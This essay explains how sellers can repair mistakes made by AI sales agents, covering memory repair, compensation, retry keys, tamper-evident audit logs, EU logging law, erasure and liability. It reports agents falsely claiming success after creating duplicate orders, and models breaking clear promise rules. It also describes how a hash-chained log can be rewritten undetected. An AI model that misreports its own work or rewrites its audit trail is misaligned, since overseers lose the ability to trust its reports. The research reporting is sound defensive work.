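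On 150 test cases with a planted memory fault, the system produced a correct new answer in 85.3%, against 77.3% for a method in which a model judged what to repair. But when a fresh agent answered the same question using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected answers went wrong again, compared with 12.1% for the model-judged method. Replaying almost the whole session cut this to 7.1% but took four times as many model calls. A seller who has repaired a mistake should therefore ask the agent the original question again before trusting it with customers. The tests used GPT-4o, a much older model, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

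A simpler method ignores links and uses only the order of events. Zhai and colleagues find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new information, return to the point just before it, undoing everything since, and continue from there. They prove that returning to this point requires the least work, provided that going further back never requires less. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the method matched the quality of a complete restart while discarding 14.6 times fewer steps. But the proof compares only points along a single sequence of events. If the agent had promised a customer a telescope an hour after writing to Ben, this method would undo that promise too.

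### Sagas and compensation

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the *saga*, database engineers' standard method for undoing a chain of actions. A saga splits a long task into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. In Ben's case, the promise would be paired with an apology, the courier booking with a cancellation, and the invoice with a credit note. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, stress that a compensation is itself an action that needs permission, can fail, and may leave some consequences in place.

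Sagas normally deal with a step that fails while the task is running. In the shop, every step succeeded, and the problem was discovered a day later. The seller's software therefore has to keep the list of compensations after the task ends, and the date each one lapses. For example, a courier might accept free cancellations only until the day before collection.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent systems that use this idea. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it plans the workflow, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, which an "undo agent" uses to reverse a batch of changes if they made matters worse by a measure of severity. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) treats a sequence of model calls and outside actions as one unit. Its effects become visible only if every required step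 succeeds. Otherwise, the software rolls back or compensates for whatever it can. The working version analyses data, where a failed attempt changes little outside the agent's own workspace. *DART* (2026) adds that restoring an earlier step can be technically possible but still wrong, because later commitments may depend on it.

POLAR checks for a remedy before the agent acts. A person who knows the business lists an inverse or compensation for each tool and scores it from 0 to 1. A sequence takes the lowest score among its steps, and the software blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. A courier booking that loses a tenth of its value on cancellation might score 0.9 and go ahead. An action with an irreversible outside effect scores 0, so the software blocks it.

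That rule is severe for a business that makes its money by sending things to customers. Across six models and three types of customer service, POLAR raised the average task score in only eight of 18 combinations. It raised the score for four of the six models in airline bookings, but in retail gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The task score doesn't measure harm prevented, so some of the loss may be acceptable. Limiting how many promises the agent may make is probably more useful than banning those it can't take back.

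### Holding outside effects until a check passes

An agent can avoid some compensation by delaying effects that others can see. *Atomix* (2026) lets tools run as soon as the agent calls them but makes their effects permanent only when the software allows it. This is useful, for example, when an agent tries several plans at once, because restoring a snapshot doesn't recall an email that a discarded plan has sent.

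*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the delay to a whole task. It makes the agent's file changes in a separate copy that only the agent can see, and holds messages and other outside actions in an "outbox". It records which result each later step used. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the whole chain of steps against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. If the chain passes, Cordon applies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. Otherwise, it discards both.

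The check covers the whole chain because each step can look harmless on its own. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both routine, but together they could put the key in the message.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows around five kinds of risk, including leaked secrets and mass deletions, and ran them on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the team designed the workflows around the gap that Cordon fills. None of the risks was a double promise. On two public sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon did no worse than the unprotected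 agent.

A separate test measured rollback on five prepared failures, each run three times.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median file differences left | Work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, missed untracked files and, in one of the failures, a change in file permissions. The comparison shows why restoring the last version may leave some unwanted changes in place, even in data the operator fully controls. When every risky task required approval, the average task took 31.35 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.55.

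None of this would have prevented the mistaken promise to Ben, because the stock record still showed a free microscope on day 3. Holding the message until the clerk entered the sale would have prevented it, but few customers will wait a day for an answer about stock. The seller could reasonably hold the courier booking, which nobody needed before day 5, and delete it from the outbox when the correction arrived. After release, Cordon can only record what it sent, and any repair has to be made through compensation.

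### Retries and request keys

Repairs run over the same unreliable networks as the original actions. Suppose the agent asks the shop's order system to reserve a microscope for Ben and gets no reply. If the system had already carried out the request and the agent sends it again, Ben has two reservations when he wanted one, and the shop tells the next customer that none are left.

An agent can try to avoid duplicates by checking whether a request succeeded before retrying it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested when this check is enough, using six simulated services, nine models and 25,930 runs. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models checked, found nothing, sent it again and created duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network delivered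 a request twice, there were duplicates in 74% of runs. Agents that had caused a duplicate reported success in 90% of cases, so their reports are an unreliable way to detect duplicates.

Li proves that lookups can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose the request for Ben's reservation has either vanished or will arrive in ten minutes. Until it arrives, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always gets the job done must resend the request if it vanished. If it would do so within ten minutes, it would also resend a request that was only delayed, and both copies would take effect.

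Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If a request can take at most 90 seconds and new entries appear in searches up to 120 seconds later, the agent can safely decide after 210 seconds. Few services publish such a limit. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, even an hour of waiting per run helped less than using a request key.

A *request key* is an identifier that the agent attaches to a request and reuses whenever it repeats the request. The service carries out each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so Ben gets one reservation however many copies arrive and in whatever order. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the models used keys in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Where duplicates still occurred, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the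 second. *RetryBench* (2026) notes that Li's data include 432 repeats of delayed requests with the original key, and none caused a duplicate. It is therefore better for the shop's software, rather than the model, to create and store the key before the first attempt.

A key works only while the service stores it, which may be for a set period. A payment service such as Stripe also requires the repeated request to have the same contents as the original. And a key identifies one intended action, so it can't prevent the clash between Ada and Ben, whose promises have different keys.

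*UndoBench* (2026) measures recovery separately from ordinary task skill, and it also found severe duplication after lost confirmations. An agent that books couriers correctly when nothing goes wrong may still book two if a confirmation is lost.

### Acting when the outcome is unclear

Many services accept no keys, and compensation can also go wrong. If the request to cancel Ben's courier times out, the seller doesn't know whether a van will come on day 6. Zhu and colleagues designed a program that chooses what to do next in such cases.

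The program starts with a list of every state the outside service might be in, such as "cancelled", "not cancelled" and "cancellation still on its way". After each reply, it removes the states that the reply rules out. It can then query the service, send a request, wait, compensate or hand the case to a person. It rejects any action that would cause a new violation in even one remaining state, however unlikely. It reports the task as complete only if the goal holds in every remaining state and will still hold after any delayed requests arrive. A compensation has to pass the same test, and the program won't undo a step while something else depends on it.

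Zhu and colleagues first compared ways of choosing among the safe actions, without a language model. They wrote 20 tasks, covering cases such as expired keys and half-finished batches, with 37 possible hidden situations in total.

| Method of choosing | Certified complete, of 37 | Fees (invented units) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2 | 0 | 0.02 s |
| Fixed rules based on what the service supports | 28 | 192 | 0.14 s |
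| Planning up to six steps ahead | 28 | 188 | 9.53 s |

Two other simple methods also completed 28 situations. Planning ahead saved four units in fees but took almost 70 times as long to compute, so a seller could use fixed rules for tasks like these. The active methods reached the goal in 30 situations, but two of these were not certified. In one, the action had succeeded but the service offered no way to confirm it. In the other, the action took effect after its permission had expired.

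The team then tested whether the planner's advice helps a language model. They ran two small models, gpt-oss-20b and glm-4.7-flash, twice on each of the 29 situations they hadn't used in a pilot. One run gave the model only the evidence, and the other added the planner's recommended next step. The safety filter was the same in both runs.

| | Evidence only | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Certified complete, of 58 | 9 | 30 |
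| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

In 21 of the 58 pairs, only the model with advice finished, and there were no pairs in which only the model without advice finished. Zhu and colleagues had fixed the analysis in advance, which makes the difference more credible. However, they didn't test advice from the fixed rules, which might have helped just as much, since the rules alone did as well as the planner. The models were also small, and larger ones may need less help.

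The bigger reservation is that the program received a complete list of possible outcomes, including how each future retry would turn out. No courier company supplies such a list. The seller should still record the cancellation as "unknown", repeat it only with a valid key, and have someone phone the courier before day 6 if the service gives no clear answer.

A compensation can also create a new commitment. If the seller offers Ben a microscope from the next delivery, that promise needs its own stock check, or the seller may break it too.

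### Restoring too much

The quickest repair is to restore a backup from before the mistake, but this also removes everything other people have done since. If the seller restored the shop's database to the morning of day 3, Ben's order, the clerk's late entry and every other sale since would disappear. Restoring a single value can also do harm. Suppose the agent cut a price from 900 to 850 on day 3 and the clerk raised it to 880 on day 4. Software that undoes the agent's change by putting back 900 overwrites the clerk's decision. Before restoring a value, the software should check that the current value is still the one the agent wrote, and ask a person if it isn't.

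Restoring an agent's memory also requires choosing the right version. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves a complete copy of the memory after every change and lets a user ask for an earlier one in plain language, such as "undo the update about the Paris trip". In tests on two public sets of long conversations, it picked exactly the right version for 20.5% and 33.4% of requests. The right version was among its top five candidates for 38.9% and 60.2%.

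Those figures reflect how hard it is to interpret a vague request, since restoring a version by its identifier involves no guesswork. A seller whose records include transaction times can ask for the memory as it stood at 10:14 on day 3. If a user asks in ordinary words instead, the software should show the version it proposes to restore and wait for the user to confirm it.

Su and colleagues also tested whether agents behaved as if later events had never happened. When answering questions from the restored point of view, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.1% with ChronoMem, 28.9% when the software only retrieved relevant passages, and 2.3% when the software left the memory unchanged and told the model to ignore later information. Telling an agent to disregard the wrong stock figure is therefore a weak substitute for removing it from what the agent sees, at least with models of that size.

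When ChronoMem restores an earlier version, it discards the later ones. An auditor who wanted to know what the agent remembered when it wrote to Ben would have to rebuild that memory from the system's log of individual changes. A bitemporal memory would instead close the later entries, hiding them from the agent but keeping them for the auditor.

Discarding those entries can also cause new double commitments. If the seller restores the agent's memory to day 2 to remove the wrong stock figure, the promise to Ben disappears too, but Ben still has the message and the invoice. The agent may then promise his microscope to somebody else, or tell him that he has no order when he asks about his delivery.

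A restored agent may also repeat its actions. *Always-On Agents* describes research in which agents restarted from a saved point and wrote requests that differed slightly from their earlier ones. Outside services treated these requests as new, so irreversible actions happened twice, and agents reused permissions they had already used up. The remedy is to record each outside action with its result and give the restored agent that result instead of letting it act again.

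Promises and outside actions should therefore be kept in a record that a memory restore doesn't change. After restoring the agent's memory to day 2, the software should load the current list of open commitments before the agent answers anyone. The agent won't remember its conversation with Ben, but the list will show that the seller owes him either a microscope or an explanation.

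## Keeping the record trustworthy and lawful

Two dates on an entry don't prove that the entry is true, that the record is complete or that nobody has altered it. On day 4 the clerk could enter a shop sale that never took place, to cover for a broken microscope. The agent could promise a microscope through a chat service that nobody had connected to the log, so the log would have no entry for the promise. Or an administrator could change "two in stock" to "one in stock" in the old database row without changing its dates. An as-of query for day 3 would then return one, although the agent had read two.

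### Five protections and their gaps

The protections below are in the order a seller would add them. They work well against altered entries but less well against omitted ones. None of them shows whether an entry was true when someone wrote it.

| Protection | Guards against | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A writer separate from the agent | An agent that omits or edits its own actions | Actions that bypass the writer |
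| Transaction time set by the system | Users who backdate entries | Administrators who can change the clock or the column |
| Hash-linked entries | Edits to individual entries | Someone who recalculates the whole chain |
| Signed checkpoints held by another party | Rewriting anything before a checkpoint | Changes made since the last checkpoint |
| Outside timestamps | Claims that an entry is older than it is | Entries that were false from the start |

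*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that includes all five in some form. The separate writer can be a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through, a helper program that intercepts its actions, or an outside monitor. The writer signs each entry with its own secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Another proposal, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), also has the log's operator sign the entries, so that an agent can't forge its own history.

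Sharif argues that an independent writer has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is plausible if an outside company runs the gateway. But a seller that runs both the agent and the gateway may have a strong incentive to change the log once Ben complains, so the remaining protections matter more in that case.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Sharif first puts each entry into a fixed layout, so that every checker gets the same result, and then computes its fingerprint with SHA-256, a standard method that produces 64 characters. The table shows three entries from the agent's exchange with Ben, with invented four-character fingerprints.

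| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Fingerprint that a checker calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock lookup returned two | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Promise lookup returned one | 7c1e | 4a90 |
| 3 | Sent promise to Ben | 4a90 | e25b |

The calculation covers the whole entry, including the stored fingerprint. Suppose someone changes entry 1 to "stock lookup returned one". A checker now calculates 93d8 for entry 1 but finds 7c1e in entry 2. The mismatch shows that entry 1 has changed since the software wrote entry 2, but not what the original figure was or who changed it.

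Someone who understands the chain can hide the change by updating the links as well.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Fingerprint that a checker calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock lookup returned one | none | 93d8 |
| 2 | Promise lookup returned one | 93d8 | b617 |
| 3 | Sent promise to Ben | b617 | 0fa2 |

By Sharif's figures, a computer needs about 0.11 milliseconds to prepare and fingerprint an entry, so it could rebuild a year's log, at 10,000 entries a day, in about seven minutes, and every link would match again. If every entry needs a new signature, the job takes about two hours and requires the signing key, which a seller who runs the log has.

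The rewritten chain can be detected only by comparing it with a copy of the old fingerprint that the seller can't change. If the seller's accountant received a signed checkpoint on day 3 with "entry 3, e25b", a chain that now gives 0fa2 for entry 3 can't be the original. With hourly checkpoints, someone can rewrite up to an hour of entries unnoticed. A dishonest seller could also keep two chains and send checkpoints from one to the accountant and from the other to a customer, so people who hold checkpoints should compare them. Sharif recommends giving someone else, such as an outside auditor, control of a second, append-only copy of the log, and comparing the two copies every hour or day.

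A chain is weakest at its end. No later entry contains the fingerprint of entry 3, so changing it breaks no link, and deleting it leaves a valid chain of two. Sharif's format closes each session with an entry that records the number of entries and a combined fingerprint of all the links. This helps if the closing entry, or a copy of it, survives.

A chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the agent also made a promise through the unconnected chat service, the three entries would still link correctly, and only a comparison with the service's own list of messages would show the missing promise.

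An outside timestamp comes from a timestamping authority, a service that signs a fingerprint together with the current time. The service receives only the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about Ben. Its signature proves that the entry existed by that time, but the entry could be older. To show how old an entry can be, the software can include the authority's previous timestamp in it. An entry that contains the 10:00 timestamp and was itself timestamped at 11:00 must have been written between those times. A request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds by Sharif's estimate, compared with about 2 for a signature. The software doesn't need a timestamp for each entry, because a timestamp for the newest one also proves that every earlier entry in the chain existed by then.

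### When clocks can't decide who was first

A tamper-proof timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that produced it. Suppose the seller lists the last microscope both in its own web shop and on another company's marketplace, and two orders arrive almost together.

| Order | Recorded time | Possible clock error | True time lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, on the marketplace | 10:00:00.120 | ±100 ms | 10:00:00.020 and 10:00:00.220 |
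| Ben, in the web shop | 10:00:00.250 | ±80 ms | 10:00:00.170 and 10:00:00.330 |

Software that sorts by timestamp puts Ada first and gives no hint of doubt. But the ranges overlap by 50 milliseconds, so Ben may have ordered first. The order is certain only if the recorded times differ by more than the two errors combined:

|*t*(Ben) − *t*(Ada)| > error(Ada) + error(Ben)

Here the difference is 130 milliseconds and the errors add up to 180. If every error within each range were equally likely and the two clocks were independent, there would be about a 4% chance that Ben was first. Those odds might settle a dispute over a microscope, but companies rarely know how their clock errors are distributed. Sharif wants an alert when a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. Two clocks that just pass that test can differ by 200 milliseconds, so you can't use them to order events that are closer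 together than that.

One alternative is a *sequencer*, a single program that numbers every order as it arrives. The English land registry's day list does this job for property claims. The numbers prevent ties, but they show only which order arrived first, so a buyer with a slow connection may lose despite ordering earlier. Both companies must also trust whoever runs the program, and neither can sell the microscope while the program is down.

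The other alternative doesn't use clocks. If the marketplace tells the web shop about Ada's order, and the shop's entry for Ben contains the fingerprint of that notice, then Ben's entry must be later, whatever the timestamps are. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport set out this way of ordering events by cause in 1978. This method can't order two events if neither party had heard from the other. The companies then can't prove which event came first, so they need a tie-break agreed in advance, such as drawing lots.

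Even a shop with one computer should number its entries. If the computer's clock runs 300 milliseconds fast and then jumps back to the right time, the next entry may have an earlier timestamp than the previous one.

### What the EU requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing job applicants or people's creditworthiness, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that sells microscopes is almost certainly not high-risk, but it might be if it also assessed whether Ben was creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

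The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not require two dates, hash chains or a copy of what the model read.

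Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's rules on keeping logs, with this year's changes marked. Providers, who put a system on the market (Article 19), and deployers, who use it (Article 26), must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to technical documentation, not logs. Six months is short for settling disputes, since customers can often sue years after a broken promise.

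The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these three logging and retention articles. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before many of those rules would have applied.

| High-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
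| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules don't apply to systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The final amendments, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. But they allow the European Commission to limit certain duties for product-related systems where other safety law gives equal protection. These include the logging duty in Article 12 and the provider's retention duty in Article 19, but not the deployer's retention duty in Article 26. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027.

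### A proposed log format

Sharif wrote *Agent Audit Trail* partly to meet these duties and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and this one is a single author's proposal, not a standard. The IETF's page for the March 2026 version lists it as an individual submission, with no recorded consensus and no assignment to any of the streams through which finished documents are published. A second version followed on 19 August and expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews or replaces it. The IETF's site also has competing drafts, including *AGTP-LOG* and a proposed audit architecture that links what a user intended to what the agent had permission to do and what it did.

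The format has twelve required fields, including the agent's name and version, the kind of action, its outcome and the previous fingerprint. A record of the exchange with Ben in this format would have three gaps that matter to an auditor.

- *One timestamp.* Each entry has the time of the event, and times may not decrease within a session. The mail service delivered Ben's message at 10:14:12 but reported this at 10:20:00. If the software had logged anything else in between, it couldn't add an entry dated 10:14:12. It would have to log the arrival of the report and store the delivery time elsewhere.
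- *Fingerprints only.* The format bars raw inputs and outputs from the log, so an auditor couldn't read the stock figure without the separate content store.
- *No unknown outcome.* An action can succeed, fail, time out, or meet with a refusal or a referral to a person. "Timeout" comes closest to describing a cancelled courier who may still turn up, but it doesn't record whether the courier company acted on the request.

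Sellers also can't rely on the draft for an accurate account of the law. The August version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date of full application, although the new dates were already in force. It also attributes the six-month minimum and a duty to follow recognised standards to Article 12, which contains neither.

### Keeping everything and the right to erasure

A bitemporal table never deletes a row, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Closing Ben's row doesn't satisfy that right, because an as-of query still returns his address. The seller has to make an exception to its no-deletion rule and remove every version of the row.

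Despite this right, a business may keep data that it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty. The rules become circular when the AI Act also applies, because its six-month minimum gives way where data protection law provides otherwise, and data protection law makes an exception for records that another law requires. Someone who knows both laws should decide such cases, preferably before the first request arrives.

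Suppose Ben asks the seller to erase his data on day 40, and a year later an auditor wants to know whether the agent promised the same microscope twice. The seller could have handled Ben's request in three ways.

| Method | What remains | What the auditor can no longer establish |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the content and keep a marker | A note that an entry existed on day 3 | Whom the agent wrote to, and whether it made a promise |
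| Destroy the encryption key | Unreadable text and an intact chain | The same, for everything under that key |
| Keep personal data outside the log | "Customer 417: promised one microscope" | That customer 417 was Ben, unless he still has his order number |

**Markers.** Sharif calls the marker a tombstone. It keeps the deleted entry's identifier, time and link, and gives the reason for the deletion. Because the content has changed, the next entry's link no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original fingerprint, which a checker accepts instead. But the next entry's link covers only the original entry, so nothing in the chain protects the tombstone's own text. A seller could replace an embarrassing entry with a tombstone and cite a request that nobody made. It would be safer to also add a new entry to the chain for each deletion, naming the person who approved it, because the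 next checkpoint would then cover that entry.

If the software encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, destroying Ben's key makes every copy of his data unreadable, including those in old backups. The chain needs no exception for the erased data if it covers the encrypted text. But destroying a single key for Ben would also make his lamp order unreadable, and the seller may need that for its accounts, so a key for each transaction is more useful. Losing a key by accident makes evidence permanently unreadable. The method fails if anyone has a spare key or an unencrypted copy, and regulators may accept it as erasure less readily than deletion.

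**Separation** interferes least with an audit, because the auditor can still see that one microscope was promised twice. It works only if the text of every message stays in the content store, because messages are full of personal details. Even then, a rare purchase at a known time may identify the buyer.

### LEDGER's deletion procedure

*LEDGER*, the agent memory with fixed rules for conflicting sources, shows how much work the marker method takes when facts come from conversations. In its running example, the user tells the agent on day 12 to forget which database the payments service runs on. By then the memory contains PostgreSQL 14 as the past value, PostgreSQL 16 as the present one, and a disputed claim of version 12. The software takes five steps to carry out the request.

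1. *Find the facts.* If the request identifies the messages that stated the fact, the software selects everything it took from them. Otherwise a language model matches the request to stored properties, and the software adds any property that the request names outright.
2. *Erase the values.* It removes current, past, disputed and unconfirmed values, so all three version numbers go.
3. *Leave a tombstone.* This shows that the user had the property deleted, but not its value.
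4. *Scrub the conversation.* In the version that also stores raw messages, the software removes the messages behind each erased value and any others that mention one. It also removes earlier messages that name the property, and earlier messages or tool calls by the agent that name the service.
5. *Block the sources.* It stores the identifiers of the removed messages so that a restart can't load them again.

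On day 13, the agent answers that the user had the fact deleted. If the user later states a new version, the memory accepts it, but the agent still won't answer questions about earlier dates.

In tests where the deletion request described the fact but gave no message identifier, *LEDGER* never sent a deleted value to the model. A system that sent the full history sent deleted values for 46 questions, though the model repeated the value to the user in only four. The comparison is uneven because that system could delete only by message identifier, so it removed nothing. The main test also involved only two or three dozen deletions, too few to rule out an occasional leak.

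The scrubbing rules still miss one kind of message. Suppose the user once wrote "the move to 15 went fine", and the model that extracts facts missed it. Because the message names neither the property nor any value in the memory, no rule catches it, and the agent may later find it and reveal the version. Broader rules would catch more of these messages but also remove more unrelated ones. In the longest test, the existing rules already removed 43 to 80 more messages per simulated history than a plain message store did, out of about 1,200. The researchers didn't measure what useful information was lost with those messages.

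Erasing past values is the step that harms an audit. If Ben has his address deleted after a parcel goes astray, nobody can use this memory to find out whether the agent sent the parcel to the address on record. The tombstone can also reveal private information. "Ben, home address: deleted" is harmless, but "Ben, medical condition: deleted" shows that Ben had a medical condition on record.

The procedure also doesn't erase saved snapshots, stored model responses or run logs, which the operator has to clear separately. An agent's action record is a run log, and the text shown to the model may contain Ben's address many times. To meet the request, the seller has to erase the address from both the agent's memory and the action record, but then can no longer check what the agent read. The seller should therefore check for open complaints before deleting anything. If there is one, the seller can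 move the relevant entries to where the agent can't access them, restrict them to the people handling the complaint, and delete them once it is closed.

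## Establishing who answers for a double promise

On day 5 Ben complains that the microscope he paid for isn't coming. The fault might lie with the clerk who entered a sale late, whoever wrote the agent's instructions or the developer of the software around the agent. An auditor can narrow this down with two as-of queries and the agent's action record. The procedure below is an inference from the database methods and court decisions on contracts made by software. No standard prescribes it.

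### The audit in five steps

1. *Fix the decision time.* The action record gives 10:14:09 on day 3 for the promise to Ben, and shows that the agent looked up the stock seven seconds earlier.
2. *Retrieve the recorded belief.* The text in front of the model and the database rows current at 10:14:02 both showed one microscope free.
3. *Retrieve the best present account of that moment.* With today as the recording cutoff, the same query shows none free.
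4. *Compare the two.* They differ by the sale that the clerk entered late.
5. *Ask what a reasonable check would have shown.* A call to the shop on day 3 might have brought the sale to light.

The fifth step requires judgement, because nobody can phone the shop before every promise. Suppose the stock figure is one too high on 10% of days, a broken promise costs the seller 60, and a call costs 3 in staff time. Before the agent promises the last free microscope, a call prevents an average loss of 6, so it is worth making. If five are free, an error of one does no harm and the call is wasted. On these assumptions, the seller should have had the agent check with the shop before it wrote to Ben. If the figure were wrong on fewer than 5% of days, the call would have cost more than it saved.

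### Four possible outcomes

Comparing the record with the best present account gives four outcomes for any promise the agent made.

| | In fact free | In fact taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Record showed it free** | Sound promise | Promise on bad data |
| **Record showed it taken** | Lucky promise | Careless promise |

The agent followed its rule, "promise only what is free", when it made the promise to Ben, but the figure it used was wrong.

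A sound promise can still end in a complaint, for instance if the clerk sells the promised microscope a day later.

An auditor who looks only at complaints will miss lucky promises. Suppose the clerk had entered a sale on day 1, the agent had ignored it and promised Ben a microscope, and the instrument sold had turned out to be a different model. Ben would get his microscope and have no reason to complain, even though the agent had broken its rule. A sample of promises that went well is therefore worth checking too.

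"In fact" means according to what the seller knows at the time of the audit. If the clerk finds on day 6 that the day 1 sale was for another model, the promise to Ben becomes sound. The audit report therefore needs a date too.

### The same promise after a prompt entry

Now suppose the clerk had entered the sale on day 1 and the agent had still written "We have a microscope for you". Ben's complaint and the best present account would be the same as before. But the promise would have been careless, because the rows current at 10:14:02 on day 3 would have shown one microscope in stock and one promised to Ada.

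To identify who was careless, the auditor needs the text the model received. If the text listed 2 in stock, the surrounding software supplied an old figure. If it left out Ada's promise, the software dropped the promise or never looked it up. If both figures were right, the auditor should read the instructions, because an agent told never to turn a customer away may have simply obeyed. If the instructions were sound as well, the model broke a clear rule. As the simulated market in *BazaarBench* showed, models do this often enough that a seller should expect it and have a conventional program check each promise.

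### Who could have prevented it

| What the audit finds | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The clerk's sale reached the record three days late | The operator who let the data lag |
| The figures were right, and the instructions rewarded promising anyway | The person who set the instructions |
| The record was right, and the model received something else | The developer of the surrounding software |
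| Two promises went out seconds apart on the same figure | The platform that offers no reservations |
| The buyer knew the item had gone | The buyer, at least in part |

In the fourth row, the audit returns "bad data" for the second promise, although nobody was slow to enter anything. The recording times distinguish this case from a late entry. A gap of three days suggests that the clerk was slow, while a gap of one second suggests that nothing in the system could refuse the second promise. A seller who knew that and still deployed an agent on the platform shares the blame.

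For the last row, suppose the clerk told Ben on day 2 that Ada had taken the last microscope, and Ben then wrote to the agent hoping its records were out of date. His knowledge would count against him under a priority rule that takes account of notice. It is less clear whether he would also lose his claim for damages.

The table doesn't list the AI agent itself. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 but spends $150 may have to pay the difference. Software has no money to pay with, and the threat of a penalty can't deter it.

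### What the seller owes without being at fault

Three questions tend to run together after a broken promise, and they have different answers.

| | Sale entered on day 4 | Sale entered on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes Ben a remedy | The seller | The seller |
| Who is to blame | The seller, if three days is too slow for a shop with an online agent | Whoever supplied the wrong text or instructions, or let the model promise unchecked |
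| What needs repair | The delay between the till and the stock record | The missing check |

The first row is the same in both weeks because, in common-law countries, a seller who breaks a contract generally owes damages no matter how careful it was. The seller needs the audit to decide what to fix and whether it can recover anything from the developer, but Ben doesn't need it.

Ben does have to show that there was a contract. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for state legislatures, stops the seller from objecting that no human saw the promise. Its section 14 appears almost word for word in state law, such as the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. Under that section, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and so can an electronic agent and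 a person. Colorado's version, in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*, includes a third rule, that the substantive law applicable to the contract determines its terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the federal E-SIGN Act applies alongside it.

The act leaves open whether "We have a microscope for you" was an offer, a promise or only information, so ordinary contract law decides that. The act also does little for a seller whose agent erred. Section 10 lets a person undo an error, such as ordering 11 microscopes instead of one, if they were dealing with a program that gave no chance to correct it, but the seller would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

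The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), drafted by the United Nations body UNCITRAL, has no legal force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties may agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone is not grounds for denying attribution, so the seller could not disown a promise just because it didn't expect the agent to make it.

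The best-known decision on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that travellers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reductions after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

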